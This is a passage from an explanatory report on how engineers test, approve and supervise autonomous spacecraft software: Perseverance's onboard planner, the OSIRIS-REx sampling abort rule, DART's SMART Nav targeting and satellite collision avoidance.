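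The testers divided the planner's behaviour into parts, such as heating, waking and the order of activities, and designed tests for each. In one test, activity C could run only if A had succeeded and B had finished. The testers forced A to fail and checked that C dropped out of the schedule. They also checked that the later activities D and E, which did not need C to succeed, still ran, because a single failure early in the day on Mars should not cancel everything after it.

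Reich and Chien count 182 such test cases, which led to 59 problem reports. Engineers fixed some problems in the software and gave operators workarounds for others, such as a new flight rule. Each workaround gave operators a permanent task to compensate for a known weakness in the software.

The testers also converted real plans from Perseverance's first several hundred sols to the new format. The planner was supposed to go into use 90 days after landing, but JPL paused its development from April 2020 to May 2022. The delay gave the testers real temperatures, battery readings and activity times. With this data, they decided they did not need formal Monte Carlo testing, in which a computer runs many randomly varied cases.

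Real plans are better than invented ones for finding problems on ordinary days, but less useful for finding rare combinations, such as an unusually cold morning on which two activities overrun and a third fails. Random variation could have produced more of these combinations, though it would not have guaranteed finding every problem, since the deadlock in Remote Agent never appeared in thousands of ground runs. The two methods find different problems, and the team could have used both.

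### Approving a plan by its likeliest day

After testing the software, the team still needed a way to approve each new plan. The original idea, which Hazelrig and colleagues describe as "simulate the multiverse", was to simulate many versions of the coming day, look for bad outcomes and change the plan to avoid them. Instead, the team simulates the most likely version, sends the plan and deals with problems if they occur.

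The team defends this on the grounds that its own restrictions leave few important differences between one possible day and another.

| Restriction or protection | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| No branching days | The rover drilling on a day when the team planned a drive |
| Limits on parallel activities | Two activities using the robotic arm at once |
| Time windows | A picture that needs afternoon light being taken in the morning |
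| Required order | Pictures of the new location coming before the drive |
| Heating rules | A motor moving before it is warm enough |
| Fault responses | A bad schedule draining the battery without anything stopping it |

The ban on branching came partly from a shortage of planning time. To allow either a drive or a drilling operation, the team would have to prepare and check both in a single shift.

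Gaines describes several other limits on the planner's authority. It cannot change the times of radio contacts. It can only start command sequences that the team has already written, so it cannot create a new arm movement. Its requests to put the rover to sleep go through the same checks as orders from Earth. The protections that already existed to catch human command errors also apply to the planner's mistakes.

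These limits give strong reason to expect that the rover will stay safe on days that nobody simulated, because they apply however the day turns out. A drive that starts an hour early still has its slip and tilt limits. The fault protection had also been in use on Mars for more than two years before the team started using the planner. The team can wait for real problems to appear because a failed activity usually means losing some time or data, and the rover can normally stay safe until the next planning shift.

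The case is weaker for predicting whether the day's work will get done. The restrictions limit the order of activities more than their timing. Fixing the order of six activities reduces 720 possible orders to one, but each activity can still start at many times. The exact time matters most for heating, where the simulation is also least reliable. Connell and colleagues explain that the simulation relies entirely on predicted temperatures and works from a predicted battery charge, while the rover can measure both.

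A plan can therefore work in the most likely version of the day and fail in one that differs only slightly. Suppose a drive must start by 13:00 and the simulation has it starting at 12:55. If the motors take ten minutes longer to warm up, the planner drops the drive. Operators call such a plan brittle. The ground software now looks for activities that need heating and have less than 15 minutes of flexibility, and adds a dummy activity 20 minutes earlier so that the rover wakes and starts heating sooner. This uses extra energy but makes the drive much less likely to miss its deadline.

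The team could go further without simulating every possibility. It could simulate each plan under the most likely conditions, on an unusually cold day, and on a day when the longest activity overruns. Chien similarly suggests using a model of how long activities might take to warn planners when a schedule is brittle. Extra simulations would take time from a shift that is already longer than the mission team wanted, but they would test the differences most likely to matter.

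### Three trials on Mars

*Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes a gradual handover of the schedule, beginning with tests on JPL's full-size copy of the rover in July and November 2022. The November test included the first drive with the planner in control. Three trials on Mars followed between May and July 2023.

| Stage | Date | What the planner did |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | May–July 2023 | Ran the rover for about 30 minutes with dummy activities that moved no mechanisms |
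| Second trial | May–July 2023 | Added heating, sleep, waking and radio contacts, still with dummy activities |
| Third trial | May–July 2023 | Ran a full sol of real science and engineering |
| First release | 5 October 2023 | Changed when activities started and ended, but kept their order |
| Second release | By May 2024 | Could change their order, extend drives and add optional activities |

The first trial included turning the planner off as well as starting activities early or late. It was sensible to test the shutoff before giving the planner a whole day, because the team needed to know they could take back control. Remote Agent's team, by contrast, had skipped its only planned trial and gone straight to full autonomy.

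Because specialists wrote the plans for the trials well in advance, the trials could show that the software worked on Mars, but not that ordinary operators could prepare a plan in one shift. The team tested whether they could in a rehearsal from 2 to 14 August 2023, using the normal staff, tools and deadlines. They sent their plans to the test rover on Earth and used the results from one simulated sol to plan the next. JPL had rarely, if ever, held a rehearsal of this size while a rover was working on Mars, and staff had to fit it into days when they had no real plan to prepare.

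The rehearsal met all but one of its objectives. It only partly succeeded in testing heating that continued from one plan into the next, which was an early sign that heating would cause trouble in operations.

### Training the people who would approve the plans

When reviewing a plan, operators had to learn to check whether every start time they allowed for a drive was acceptable, rather than whether a single time, such as 13:12, was good. In July 2023, more than 150 staff attended a seven-session "flight school" with over ten hours of material. Smaller groups also practised planning in tabletop exercises, including one in August on switching between the old and new methods.

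On 25 August, six weeks before the planner took control, operators began writing time windows and other conditions as part of their normal work. This let them practise while the rover was still following fixed times, so a badly chosen condition could not yet make it behave unexpectedly.

For about the first six months, each shift also had an expert in the new system, called the Onboard Planner Chair, who helped colleagues check new plans and worked out what the rover had actually done. The second task was new because the plan sent from Earth had usually been a good record of the day under the old method, but with the onboard planner, the rover's activities could differ considerably from that plan. Software now rebuilds the schedule from telemetry so that the next shift can start from what really happened.

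The temporary role meant that 150 people did not all have to become experts before the first day. It also gave the team a natural point to ask whether everyone else had learned enough. When the role ended, other engineers took over its duties.

### A cautious first release

In the planner's first release, activities could move earlier or later and the gaps between them could shrink, but their order stayed the same. The ground software automatically added conditions to every plan to preserve the order, reduce parallel activities and limit how far each activity could shift. The rover's software could already do more, and the team relaxed these conditions as it gained experience.

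This made the early plans much easier to predict but limited the benefits. If an activity finished early, the rover could sleep but could not use the spare energy for extra science. Parjan and Gaines report that in the first weeks the rover had to discard about 20% of the energy it saved because the battery was too full to store it.

The second release let operators mark activities as optional, which the rover would do only if it had enough time and energy. One scientist was delighted when a movie of dust devils ran two hours earlier than planned, at a better time of day for seeing them. Operators now approve outcomes like this one, which they had allowed but not chosen.

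Simulating only the most likely day is also harder to justify when activities are optional. Five optional activities can be included or left out in 32 combinations, not counting changes in order. Most combinations should be harmless because the other restrictions still apply. But the first release gave the team better evidence about fixed-order schedules than about the freer schedules that came later.

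### The functions nobody switched on

Several of the planner's functions have never been part of normal operations. They include checking whether there is room for an activity's data, lengthening an activity when there is spare time, pausing an activity during a radio contact, and choosing between alternative versions of an activity. The team decided that these would not be useful enough to justify testing them and teaching people to use them. It also dropped a planned third release because the first two had brought most of the benefits.

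Operators had to give the planner less flexibility than usual with other equipment. When a heater on the sample-handling arm turns on or off, it puts a mechanical load on the arm, which can disturb the arm's force measurements. Operators therefore have to keep the rover awake through several activities when the planner might otherwise let it sleep. SHERLOC, an instrument that looks for organic chemicals in rocks, also needs tighter control because its range of safe temperatures is so narrow.

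These choices make oversight easier by leaving functions out, since operators do not need to predict the behaviour of a function that never runs. The rover loses some efficiency as a result, but that is easier to accept than another source of surprises.

### When the team would have gone back

The team also wrote down what might make it return to the old method. Most of these criteria concerned the people on the ground.

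| Problem | Agreed response |
|---|---|
| A ten-hour shift on the first day | Accept it if the causes looked temporary |
| Several plans for single sols in a row taking 8 to 8.5 hours | Reassess, and look for the cause |
| Simulation faults that left a gap in the checking of commands | Consider going back |
| Too many workarounds | Add up how complex they were and how long they took for each role, then consider going back |
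| Any strange behaviour in the rover's heating | Probably go back |

Paying attention to workload makes sense because tired people miss errors. A planner that worked perfectly could still make the mission less safe if operators needed ten hours a day to check its plans. Counting workarounds is also a good idea, since each one may look minor by itself. The team set a Thursday deadline for choosing the method for Friday's three-sol plan, so that nobody would have to rush the decision.

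But the criteria left a lot to judgement. "Probably go back" did not commit the team to a rollback, and the heating criterion did not define strange behaviour or give a temperature at which to act. Heating problems did occur later, and the team did not roll back. That may have been the right decision, since the team had learned more about the problems by then, but the criterion was too vague to tell whether anyone had broken it. Even so, the team was better prepared than Hitomi's, which had no written criteria for moving from one stage to the next.

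### The old method is still needed

According to Hazelrig and colleagues, the team has not gone back to the old method for normal planning since October 2023. It still uses fixed sequences when the rover is in safe mode and during flight software updates. It also used them around solar conjunction, from 8 November to 1 December 2023, when the rover operated without commands from Earth.

Keeping the old method gives operators a fallback if the planner fails, but they must stay practiced in it. Before the release, the team worried that supporting two methods indefinitely would require extra training and make errors more likely. The problem may grow as experienced staff leave and new operators learn mainly on the planner. Those operators could then have to use an unfamiliar method while the rover is in safe mode, when mistakes matter most. Regular practice with fixed sequences on the test rover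 would reduce this risk.

### Results up to December 2025

All the published results come from JPL, mostly from people who built or introduced the planner. The results show that it has been in regular use for a long time.

| Up to | Plans | Sols | Activities requested by the team | Distance driven | Rock cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | 257 | 429 | 7,810 | 13 km | 4 |
| 25 September 2025 | 384 | 656 | 11,864 | 17.4 km | 8 |
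| December 2025 | Over 400 | Over 700 | Over 12,000 | Over 20 km | More than 10 |

The last row comes from the summary of a talk Chien prepared for October 2026. The first two rows include rock samples, although some people had expected drilling to remain too complex and risky for the planner. The team began using the planner on sampling days about a week after the release.

Gaines credits the planner with nearly 800 metres of extra driving in its first year and reports better measurements from SHERLOC, because the instrument no longer gets warmer than necessary while it waits. Neither result comes from a controlled comparison, but both follow directly from how the planner works. The time saved across the whole mission is harder to estimate. During development, JPL predicted a saving of about 70 sols in the rover's main mission, but the planner entered use too late to test that forecast.

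In what he calls an informal analysis, Chien also reports that the rover completed 96% of its optional activities over more than 300 sols, starting with sol 1319. These added about 7.7% to the other activities. Operators had marked them as optional because the rover might not have enough time or power, but it nearly always did. The high success rate partly reflects the ground team's cautious energy estimates. With more accurate estimates, the team could make more of these activities a firm part of the plan. It might then attempt more ambitious optional ones, and the success rate could fall even as the rover did more science.

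### What the anomaly reports show

Between October 2023 and March 2025, the team filed 159 reports of unexpected problems, 25 of which involved the planner or its ground tools. Waldram counted anything connected with the new way of working. Most of the problems were found on the ground, many during simulation, and none made the team stop using the planner.

Six reports concerned activities that failed. The team attributes three and a half of these to errors in heating data, one and a half to the flight software and one to a ground procedure, presumably because one failure had two causes. The errors in heating data are especially relevant to how the team approves plans, because the simulator uses heating predictions and people still have to review some of the data by hand.

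These numbers do not show whether the planner is more or less reliable than the old method. A new system attracts attention, so people may report problems they would once have ignored. There is also no published count of similar failures in the months before the release. The team rated the planner as riskier than the old method when it was introduced, but by March 2025 it rated the two as equally risky.

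The lack of any forced return is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about very rare failures. If a serious failure had a 1 in 220 chance per sol, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 656 sols. The true rate is probably lower, but these results cannot show how much lower. Maimone and colleagues report that JPL has been asked to keep the rover working for more than another decade, or about 3,500 sols. A failure with a 1 in 1,000 chance per sol would probably happen several times in that period, so the fault protection remains important even if the planner continues to work well.

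### Three power models and no simple explanation

Operators sometimes struggle to understand what the planner does. In March 2025 Hazelrig and colleagues reported that the system used three models of the rover's power, which the team had still not reconciled. One model may predict that the battery will run too low while another shows enough energy for an extra observation. Operators take advantage of this mismatch by marking activities as optional. The ground model then leaves them out of its energy total, and the rover often has enough power to do them anyway.

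This is safe only if the onboard estimate of battery charge is right, since operators have not confirmed that there will be enough energy for everything. The minimum charge and the fault protection provide further checks. The more common problem is probably that when the rover does something unexpected, operators may not know whether a component has failed or two models gave different results.

Engineers built workarounds into Perseverance's onboard planner to fit the limits of the existing hardware and software. These workarounds reduced the planner's margins for heating, sometimes below zero, which left an activity with less time than it needed. Operators could not see these changes in their tools, so the rover sometimes seemed to do things that were physically impossible.

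Operators can often trace a failure in a fixed sequence to a wrong command. With the planner, an activity may be missing even when every command is correct, perhaps because a motor was cold, an earlier activity ran long or the planner made a certain choice several schedules before. Hazelrig and colleagues say such failures can shake experienced operators' confidence and leave them feeling helpless. Operators tolerate this because the planner is so useful the rest of the time.

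Engineers can investigate a schedule by rerunning the scheduling code on the ground with the conditions the rover recorded. This shows each step in far more detail than the rover could send back every day. It is much better than guessing from the final schedule why the planner produced it, although someone still has to understand the code well enough to interpret the result.

That knowledge may become harder to find. By March 2025 the mission no longer had a dedicated team developing and testing the planner's flight software. Several of the planner's builders still worked on the mission and helped when problems arose, but JPL has since had further layoffs. Operators can run the planner every day without knowing how it was built, but they are most likely to need its builders when it does something nobody expected.

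## OSIRIS-REx and DART: decisions too fast for the ground

When one of Perseverance's activities fails, the rover can usually wait safely until the next planning shift. OSIRIS-REx and DART, two NASA spacecraft sent to asteroids, could not wait in the last minutes of their main task. OSIRIS-REx touched the asteroid Bennu in October 2020 to collect a sample. DART deliberately crashed into the asteroid Dimorphos in September 2022 to test whether an impact could change an asteroid's orbit. People on the ground could not respond in time during those last minutes, so they had to decide in advance what the software would do.

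### A surface too rough for the laser

OSIRIS-REx reached Bennu, which is about 500 metres wide, in late 2018. It was supposed to descend slowly, press a collecting head against the surface and back away with at least 60 grams of material. Observations from Earth of how quickly Bennu warms and cools had suggested large areas of fine material, like a beach. Engineers therefore designed the spacecraft to touch down within 25 metres of a chosen point, according to Burns, who managed the project, and Lauretta, who led its science, in *OSIRIS-REx Operational Key Decision Points* (2025).

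Pictures taken on arrival showed boulders almost everywhere. Berry, Getzandanner and colleagues put the radius of the largest hazard-free sites at 8 metres in *Revisiting OSIRIS-REx Touch-and-Go (TAG) Performance Given the Realities of Asteroid Bennu*. That matches NASA's figure of 16 metres across, although Burns and Lauretta later put the radius at 4 metres. Even with a radius of 8 metres, a site would have only a tenth of the area that the design assumed.

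The original guidance system used lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. It could measure the spacecraft's height but couldn't directly measure sideways drift. Even the height was misleading over rough ground, because passing over a ten-metre boulder would lower the reading by ten metres even if the spacecraft was on course.

The team switched to Natural Feature Tracking (NFT), which works out the spacecraft's position from images of the asteroid's surface. Lockheed Martin's *NFT's Journey from Understudy to Center Stage* (2019) describes it as a backup that was not in the original plan. Burns and Lauretta explain that the mission added it because the lidar was running late. It also happened to suit a rocky asteroid.

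### The feature catalogue and the hazard map

To give NFT a catalogue of landmarks, the team built three-dimensional models of the terrain from the spacecraft's pictures and chose features for the software to look for. As *Autonomous Navigation Performance Using Natural Feature Tracking* describes, the software draws each feature as it should appear from the spacecraft's estimated position, then searches for the match in a new picture. If a rock appears 20 pixels to the left of where it should be, and each pixel covers 5 centimetres of ground, the estimate may be about a metre off. The software combines many such matches to correct its estimates of the spacecraft's position and velocity.

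The team also had to decide where contact would be dangerous. The pre-arrival plan, described in *OSIRIS-REx* (2017), was to map every object larger than 21 centimetres and classify the terrain as safe or unsafe. But on Bennu, even clear ground could be dangerous if there was a boulder nearby. The spacecraft might tip by as much as 25 degrees on contact, and its departure burn could then drive it into the boulder. The new hazard map therefore marked places where touching down could lead to such a collision.

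Lockheed Martin's engineers sent up a software patch that used this map during the descent. At a height of 5 metres, the software predicted where the spacecraft would touch and how far off that prediction might be. It then calculated the probability that the spacecraft would touch a hazardous area. If the probability was above a threshold, the spacecraft would fire its thrusters and leave.

Berry and colleagues assumed that the predicted contact point would almost always be within 1.27 metres of the true one (three standard deviations). If the predicted point is half a metre from a hazard with a straight edge, the spacecraft has about a 12% chance of touching the hazard. At one metre, the chance is about 1%. A threshold between 1% and 12% would therefore end an attempt predicted to land half a metre from the hazard but allow one predicted to land a metre away.

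The team chose the threshold by working backwards from the risk it would accept. Berry and colleagues set the total chance of an unsafe contact at a site to 0.5%, which left a margin below the mission's 1% limit. They coloured the map to show what the spacecraft would do at every point:

| Colour | Meaning | If the software predicts contact there |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Hazard | Back away |
| Yellow | Too close to a hazard | Back away |
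| Green | No hazard | Continue |
| Pink | Hazard too small to reach the threshold | Continue |

The pink areas are the most informative part of the map for anyone who has to approve it, because they show the hazards the team knowingly accepted. A stricter threshold would have turned some of them red, but would also have made the spacecraft abandon more attempts that would have succeeded.

The original software could abort only if the spacecraft strayed too far from the centre of the site. The new rule let the team approve a site smaller than the spacecraft's expected aiming error, because the spacecraft would abort before contact if it drifted towards a boulder.

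### Choosing a site, then rehearsing

Two sites remained by late 2019. Nightingale had more fine material to collect, but Osprey had fewer hazards, and an attempt there was about a tenth as likely to end in an abort. The mission's planning board could not agree. Most members preferred Nightingale, while a minority thought any attempt that reached the surface would probably collect enough.

The majority's argument depended on the abort rule. An abort at Nightingale, estimated to be less than 8% likely, would delay sampling but leave the spacecraft able to try again. A poor sample from Osprey would be harder to deal with, because the team might not know it was poor. The collecting head had no scale, and a mesh partly hid its contents from the camera. Burns and Lauretta chose Nightingale in December 2019, and the head of NASA's science directorate agreed.

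Site selection was the first of four key decisions that the mission had identified before launch. The others were whether to go ahead with the collection, when to store the sample and whether to release it for landing on Earth. Leaders had planned to make the go/no-go decision on collection before the first rehearsal. After the switch to NFT, they postponed it until after that rehearsal so they could see how the new system performed at Bennu before committing to it.

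In the full descent, the spacecraft would leave orbit about a kilometre from Bennu's centre and, four hours later, reach a point called Checkpoint, 125 metres above the site. Until then, its path would miss the asteroid if the next burn failed. At Checkpoint, NFT would adjust the coming burns. Ten minutes later, at a height of 50 metres, the Matchpoint burn would match the spacecraft's sideways speed to Bennu's rotation. The spacecraft would then fall to the surface and touch down at 10 centimetres a second.

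The first rehearsal, on 14 April 2020, included the Checkpoint burn, and the second, on 11 August, continued through Matchpoint. After the first rehearsal, engineers compared the path NFT had predicted with their own reconstruction. Stopping partway gave people time to study each step that they would not have during the real descent.

### Twenty minutes at Bennu

On 20 October 2020, OSIRIS-REx was nearly twice as far from Earth as the Sun is, and a radio signal took roughly 17 minutes to travel each way. The spacecraft needed only about 20 minutes to get from Checkpoint to the surface, so if something went wrong at Checkpoint, a reply from Earth would arrive more than ten minutes after the spacecraft had touched the surface.

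The team received NFT's updates on the likelihood of an abort but could not act on them. When they heard that the spacecraft had passed the 5-metre check, it had already touched Bennu about 15 minutes earlier. *Contact with Bennu! Flight Performance Versus Prediction of OSIRIS-REx TAG Sample Collection* (2022) reports that the spacecraft landed within a metre of the target. It collected a sample on the first attempt, and the capsule brought 121.6 grams back to Earth in September 2023, twice the required amount.

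The successful descent is good evidence for the navigation and the rehearsals, but weaker evidence for the abort rule, which it never triggered. The rule also relied on NFT for both the predicted contact point and its uncertainty, a weakness that success could not reveal. If NFT had matched the wrong rocks and reported low uncertainty, the check would have used the wrong part of the map. Run-time assurance, in which a separately verified monitor can override a controller, aims to avoid such shared errors. The OSIRIS-REx team instead looked for them beforehand, through the rehearsals and a review of NFT by independent navigation experts.

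### How DART found its target

DART's speed was a bigger obstacle to ground control than its distance from Earth. It was only 11 million kilometres away, with a signal delay of 38 seconds each way according to Gizmodo's *What to Expect If NASA's DART Spacecraft Misses the Asteroid*. But it was approaching its target, Dimorphos, at about 6 kilometres a second, and Dimorphos was only about 150 metres wide. Dimorphos orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos, and DART's camera could not distinguish the two until the last couple of hours. Navigators on the ground would have been too slow even with no signal delay. *Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART)* (Bellerose, Bhaskaran and colleagues, 2023) explains that they usually need a few hours to calculate a spacecraft's path.

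Controllers on the ground therefore aimed DART at the pair, and its software steered it the rest of the way. In the last month before impact, navigators at JPL used pictures from the spacecraft to refine their estimates of its path and of Didymos's orbit. Without this work, DART would have missed. They wanted to deliver it with an uncertainty of less than 15 kilometres. According to JPL, controllers were to command the last correction about 24 hours before impact.

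The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built and operated DART and wrote its guidance software, SMART Nav. Rehm's pre-launch APL article *SMART Nav* describes a cycle that repeats about once a second. The software finds patches of light in the latest picture and calculates the centre of each. Once it detects two asteroids, it selects the smaller one. It then predicts where that asteroid will be relative to DART's path and decides whether a burn is worth the fuel.

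Until it could detect Dimorphos reliably, SMART Nav was to steer towards Didymos. Most of the times below come from *Successful Kinetic Impact into an Asteroid for Planetary Defense* (Daly, Ernst and colleagues, 2023). The time tracking started comes from *DART Mission*, slides by DART's engineers (Adams, Smith and colleagues, 2023).

| UTC, 26 September 2022 | Time to impact | Event |
|---|---|---|
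| 19:09:24 | 4 h 5 min | SMART Nav takes control of navigation |
| About 22:01 | 73 min | It first detects Dimorphos |
| About 22:06 | 68 min | It starts tracking Dimorphos |
| About 22:24 | 50 min | It starts steering towards Dimorphos |
| 23:11:52 | 2 min 32 s | Steering ends, to keep the last pictures sharp |
| 23:14:22 | 1.8 s | DART takes its last complete picture |
| 23:14:23 | 0.9 s | DART takes its last picture, which reaches Earth only in part |
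| 23:14:24 | 0 | Impact |

Adams and colleagues report that SMART Nav made no burns in its first three hours in control. After it switched to Dimorphos, it used the thrusters about 60% of the time.

DART hit within 25 metres of Dimorphos's centre and within 2 metres of the centre of its sunlit area, the only part visible to the camera. The difference was harmless here, but on a narrower or more irregular asteroid, the centre of the sunlit area might be much closer to the edge.

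### Preparing for an asteroid nobody had seen

No one knew what Dimorphos looked like, so the team could not make a hazard map or a catalogue of its rocks. Instead, they ran between 10,000 and 20,000 simulations of the last four hours before impact, by one engineer's estimate. They tried asteroids shaped like potatoes, dog bones and rubber ducks, and varied how much light the surfaces reflected. In early runs, DART often missed. For example, a shadow across Didymos could make it look like two objects, and the software would choose the wrong patch of light. The team also had to allow for a possible third asteroid, undiscovered and smaller than Dimorphos.

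Simulations could not reveal everything about the spacecraft. O'Shaughnessy, Hefter and colleagues (2023), in *DART Guidance, Navigation and Control*, write that the project had streamlined pre-launch testing to save time and money, which made tests in flight more important. One series of tests showed that the angle between the camera and the star tracker was drifting back and forth every 30 minutes. Richman, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, in *DART Guidance & Control, System Performance, and Challenges*, traced this to a heater that slightly warped the structure as it switched on and off. Engineers changed the software to switch the heater much more often, and the angle stabilised.

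The team also tested SMART Nav by pointing the spacecraft's camera at Jupiter. As the moon Europa came out from behind the planet, the software had to pick out a small light beside a large one, much as it would with Dimorphos. The team already knew the correct answer, and they had time to check the software's choice and change its settings before the next test.

### What controllers could still do

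SMART Nav's control could be revoked. A software switch determined whether the thrusters took commands from SMART Nav or from the ground, and they carried out both in the same way. DART sent back a picture every second, and a control-room display, which Johns Hopkins APL has published, helped controllers follow how SMART Nav was choosing its target.

Accounts of how late controllers could intervene appear to differ. Rehm says they could no longer take back control in the last half hour. Four days before the impact, SpaceNews reported that they would be able to send commands until the final minutes. Both are probably right, because controllers would have to calculate and check a burn to take over the steering, but could send a prepared command in moments.

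Controllers could do nothing about a problem that first appeared less than 3 minutes and 56 seconds before impact, even if they responded instantly. A picture took 38 seconds to reach Earth and about eight more to process, and a command took another 38 seconds to return. The command had to arrive before steering ended, 2 minutes and 32 seconds before impact.

The DART team had prepared for 21 contingencies. If Dimorphos looked too dim, they could adjust the camera. If SMART Nav confused the two asteroids, they could command it to switch targets. The last contingency was a miss, in which case controllers would save the data that might explain it, conserve fuel and look for another asteroid to aim at. Foust reports in *Applied planetary science* that the team needed none of the 21 plans.

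### Backing away and pressing on

OSIRIS-REx could abort a sampling attempt when in doubt. Its designers had allowed for up to three attempts, so a needless abort would waste time and fuel but would not end the mission. That justified a strict abort threshold, even though it would cause more false alarms.

A rule that ended DART's approach when SMART Nav was unsure would have protected the spacecraft, but DART would have missed the asteroid it was built to hit. The software therefore had to choose a target even from poor evidence. Rehm quotes Michelle Chen, who led the SMART Nav team, as saying there was no "Plan B". The contingency for a miss offered only a possible later encounter, perhaps with a different asteroid.

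Only OSIRIS-REx had a safe exit, but controllers had more opportunity to supervise DART live. Nobody could order OSIRIS-REx to leave in the last 20 minutes, so people were not on the loop for its decision to touch the surface. They were on the loop for DART's choice of target, because 18 minutes passed between the start of tracking and the first burn towards Dimorphos. With a delay of 38 seconds, controllers had time to see which object SMART Nav had selected and correct it.

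### Is approving a threshold oversight?

A critic could say that the OSIRIS-REx team never oversaw the decision that mattered. The team approved a probability threshold and a hazard map, and ten months after it chose the site, the spacecraft's computer decided, without human confirmation, that one particular spot was safe enough. On this view, approving the threshold only formalized the team's delegation of the decision to the computer.

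The usual reply, that the delay permits no other kind of oversight, is true of the final descent at Bennu. But the team could still have refused to make the attempt if the only available oversight were poor. The reply is weaker for DART, where people could directly supervise the choice of target until the last few minutes.

A better defence is that the OSIRIS-REx team knew what it was approving at Bennu. For any place on the map, the team could see whether the spacecraft would continue or leave. It had also estimated how likely the spacecraft was to abort or be damaged. A controller with a live picture and 50 seconds until contact would probably have judged these risks less well than the team did over several months.

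DART's team could not approve its software in the same way. Nobody could list the software's possible decisions, because the pictures it would use did not exist yet. The team had to trust it because it had hit simulated asteroids thousands of times. Those results are still evidence, but their value depends on how closely the simulated asteroids resembled the real one. When reviewers cannot inspect decisions in advance, the ability to correct them live matters more, and DART's contingency plans gave the team some of that ability.

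A live controller at Bennu could have noticed something the rule did not measure. The check at 5 metres covered where the spacecraft would touch, but not how the ground would respond. The surface gave way, and the collecting head sank almost half a metre. Generous margins can protect against surprises that no threshold accounts for. The spacecraft got away safely because engineers had made the departure burn, at 70 centimetres a second, strong enough for the worst contact they had modelled.

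### Outside the prepared cases

Two days after the collection, pictures showed pieces of Bennu drifting out of the collecting head, and each movement of the arm shook out more. A rock had wedged open the flap meant to keep the sample in, which had never happened in ground tests.

The team had agreed in advance to decide whether to keep the sample by estimating its mass. The spacecraft would spin with its arm extended, and engineers would estimate the mass from the way it turned. The estimate could be off by 45 grams in either direction (three standard deviations), so they wanted a reading above 80 grams to be more than 90% sure of having 60. But spinning would have thrown out more of the sample, so the leaders skipped the measurement and stored the sample early, again with the agreement of NASA's head of science. They could depart from the procedure because the spacecraft was safe and they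 had days to decide.

In the last four minutes before DART's impact, nobody could have changed the plan. If a situation had arisen that neither the simulations nor the contingency plans covered, SMART Nav would have kept applying its rules to whatever patches of light it detected.

In 2005 an earlier NASA spacecraft, also called DART, collided with a satellite it was supposed to manoeuvre around by itself for 24 hours. After about 11 hours, it detected that its fuel had run out and began to depart, following a prepared rule for low fuel. According to NASA's overview of the mishap, the collision had happened 3 minutes and 49 seconds earlier, and nobody knew at the time.

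## Satellite collision avoidance: from human analysts to automatic manoeuvres

Every satellite in low Earth orbit runs some risk of hitting another satellite or a piece of debris. Operators usually get days of warning, so they have time to decide whether to move the satellite. The European Space Agency (ESA) still largely relies on people to make this decision. SpaceX has automated it on board its Starlink internet satellites, which together make more than a thousand avoidance manoeuvres a day.

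### How people decide to move a satellite

The US military tracks and catalogues objects in orbit. Operators send it their satellites' expected paths, including planned manoeuvres. According to NASA's *Nonreimbursable Space Act Agreement* (2021) with SpaceX, the military then compares these paths with the catalogue about a week ahead and warns operators of close approaches. Each warning gives the predicted positions and velocities of both objects at their closest point, with the uncertainty in each.

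A typical satellite in low orbit gets hundreds of warnings a week. After filtering, about two still need detailed work by an analyst, according to SpaceNews.

At ESA, the Space Debris Office calculates the probability of a collision. If it exceeds 1 in 10,000, the agency's threshold for a manoeuvre (ESA, 2019), engineers design a small burn, check that the new path does not create another dangerous approach, and send the commands. They keep watching the data until late in the process, because better tracking may show that no manoeuvre is needed. If the other object is a working satellite, they also have to find out what its operator intends to do.

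### A probability decision in numbers

Suppose two satellites will collide if their centres come within a distance *R* of each other. Their expected miss distance is *d*, and the uncertainty in their relative position is *σ* (one standard deviation, the same in both directions across their path). If *R* is much smaller than *σ*, the probability of a collision is roughly:

*P ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × e^(−d² / 2σ²)*

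With *R* set at 10 metres, a decision might go like this:

| Situation (all figures invented) | Miss distance | Uncertainty | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three days before | 600 m | 300 m | 1 in 13,300 | Wait for more data |
| One day before, if the distance holds | 600 m | 150 m | 1 in 1.3 million | Stay |
| One day before, if the distance shrinks | 150 m | 150 m | 1 in 740 | Plan a manoeuvre |
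| With a manoeuvre that adds 350 m | 500 m | 150 m | 1 in 116,000 | Send the commands |

Waiting for better data resolves the first case. But a low probability can also mean that the objects' positions are poorly known. If the uncertainty were 3 kilometres, even two satellites predicted to hit each other head-on would have a collision probability of only 1 in 180,000, which is below ESA's threshold for action.

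### Aeolus and Starlink 44

In late August 2019, US data showed that Aeolus, an ESA satellite that measured winds, might pass dangerously close to Starlink 44 at 11:02 UTC on 2 September. Starlink 44 was one of the first 60 satellites in the Starlink fleet.

ESA contacted SpaceX on Wednesday 28 August, when the collision probability was about 1 in 50,000, according to a later statement by SpaceX. Within a day, SpaceX told ESA that it had no plan to act. On Thursday evening the probability passed ESA's threshold for the first time, and ESA prepared a manoeuvre that would raise Aeolus by 350 metres. By Sunday the probability was around 1 in 1,000. ESA made the final decision and sent the commands. Aeolus fired its thrusters three times on Monday morning, half an orbit before the closest approach, and contacted the ground as expected about half an hour after the approach.

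According to Gizmodo Australia, Holger Krag, ESA's head of space safety, said ESA had also shared its manoeuvre plans. But in a statement on 3 September, SpaceX said a bug in its on-call paging system had kept its operator from seeing the messages about the higher risk. SpaceX said it would otherwise have worked out with ESA which satellite should move.

ESA thought the early contact had been valuable because it could move Aeolus knowing that Starlink 44 would stay on its predicted path. But SpaceX had given its answer when the risk was much lower, and might well have changed its mind if it had seen the risk rise. The missed messages did no harm because SpaceX's operator did nothing. If the operator had seen the new US data but not ESA's messages, both satellites might have moved.

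Orbital mechanics left plenty of time to send a command. The weak point was that the two teams relied on an exchange of emails and had no agreed rule about whose satellite should move. Krag said nobody was at fault but called negotiation by email "an archaic process".

### ESA's steps towards automation

ESA began its Collision Risk Estimation and Automated Mitigation project in 2020. According to ESA's *CREAM* (2025), the prototype still ran on the ground in August 2025. It could issue alerts, generate manoeuvres for ground teams to carry out and help operators coordinate. ESA was about to expand its pilot use and was preparing demonstrations in orbit, some on other missions' satellites and one on a dedicated mission.

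The project also tries to automate the kind of coordination between operators that failed in 2019. If two operators disagree about a proposed manoeuvre, the system could refer the dispute to a mediation service. Regulators could use the system to monitor compliance with whatever rules they eventually adopt. A related project, TU Darmstadt's *Rules4CREAM*, aims to supply suitable rules.

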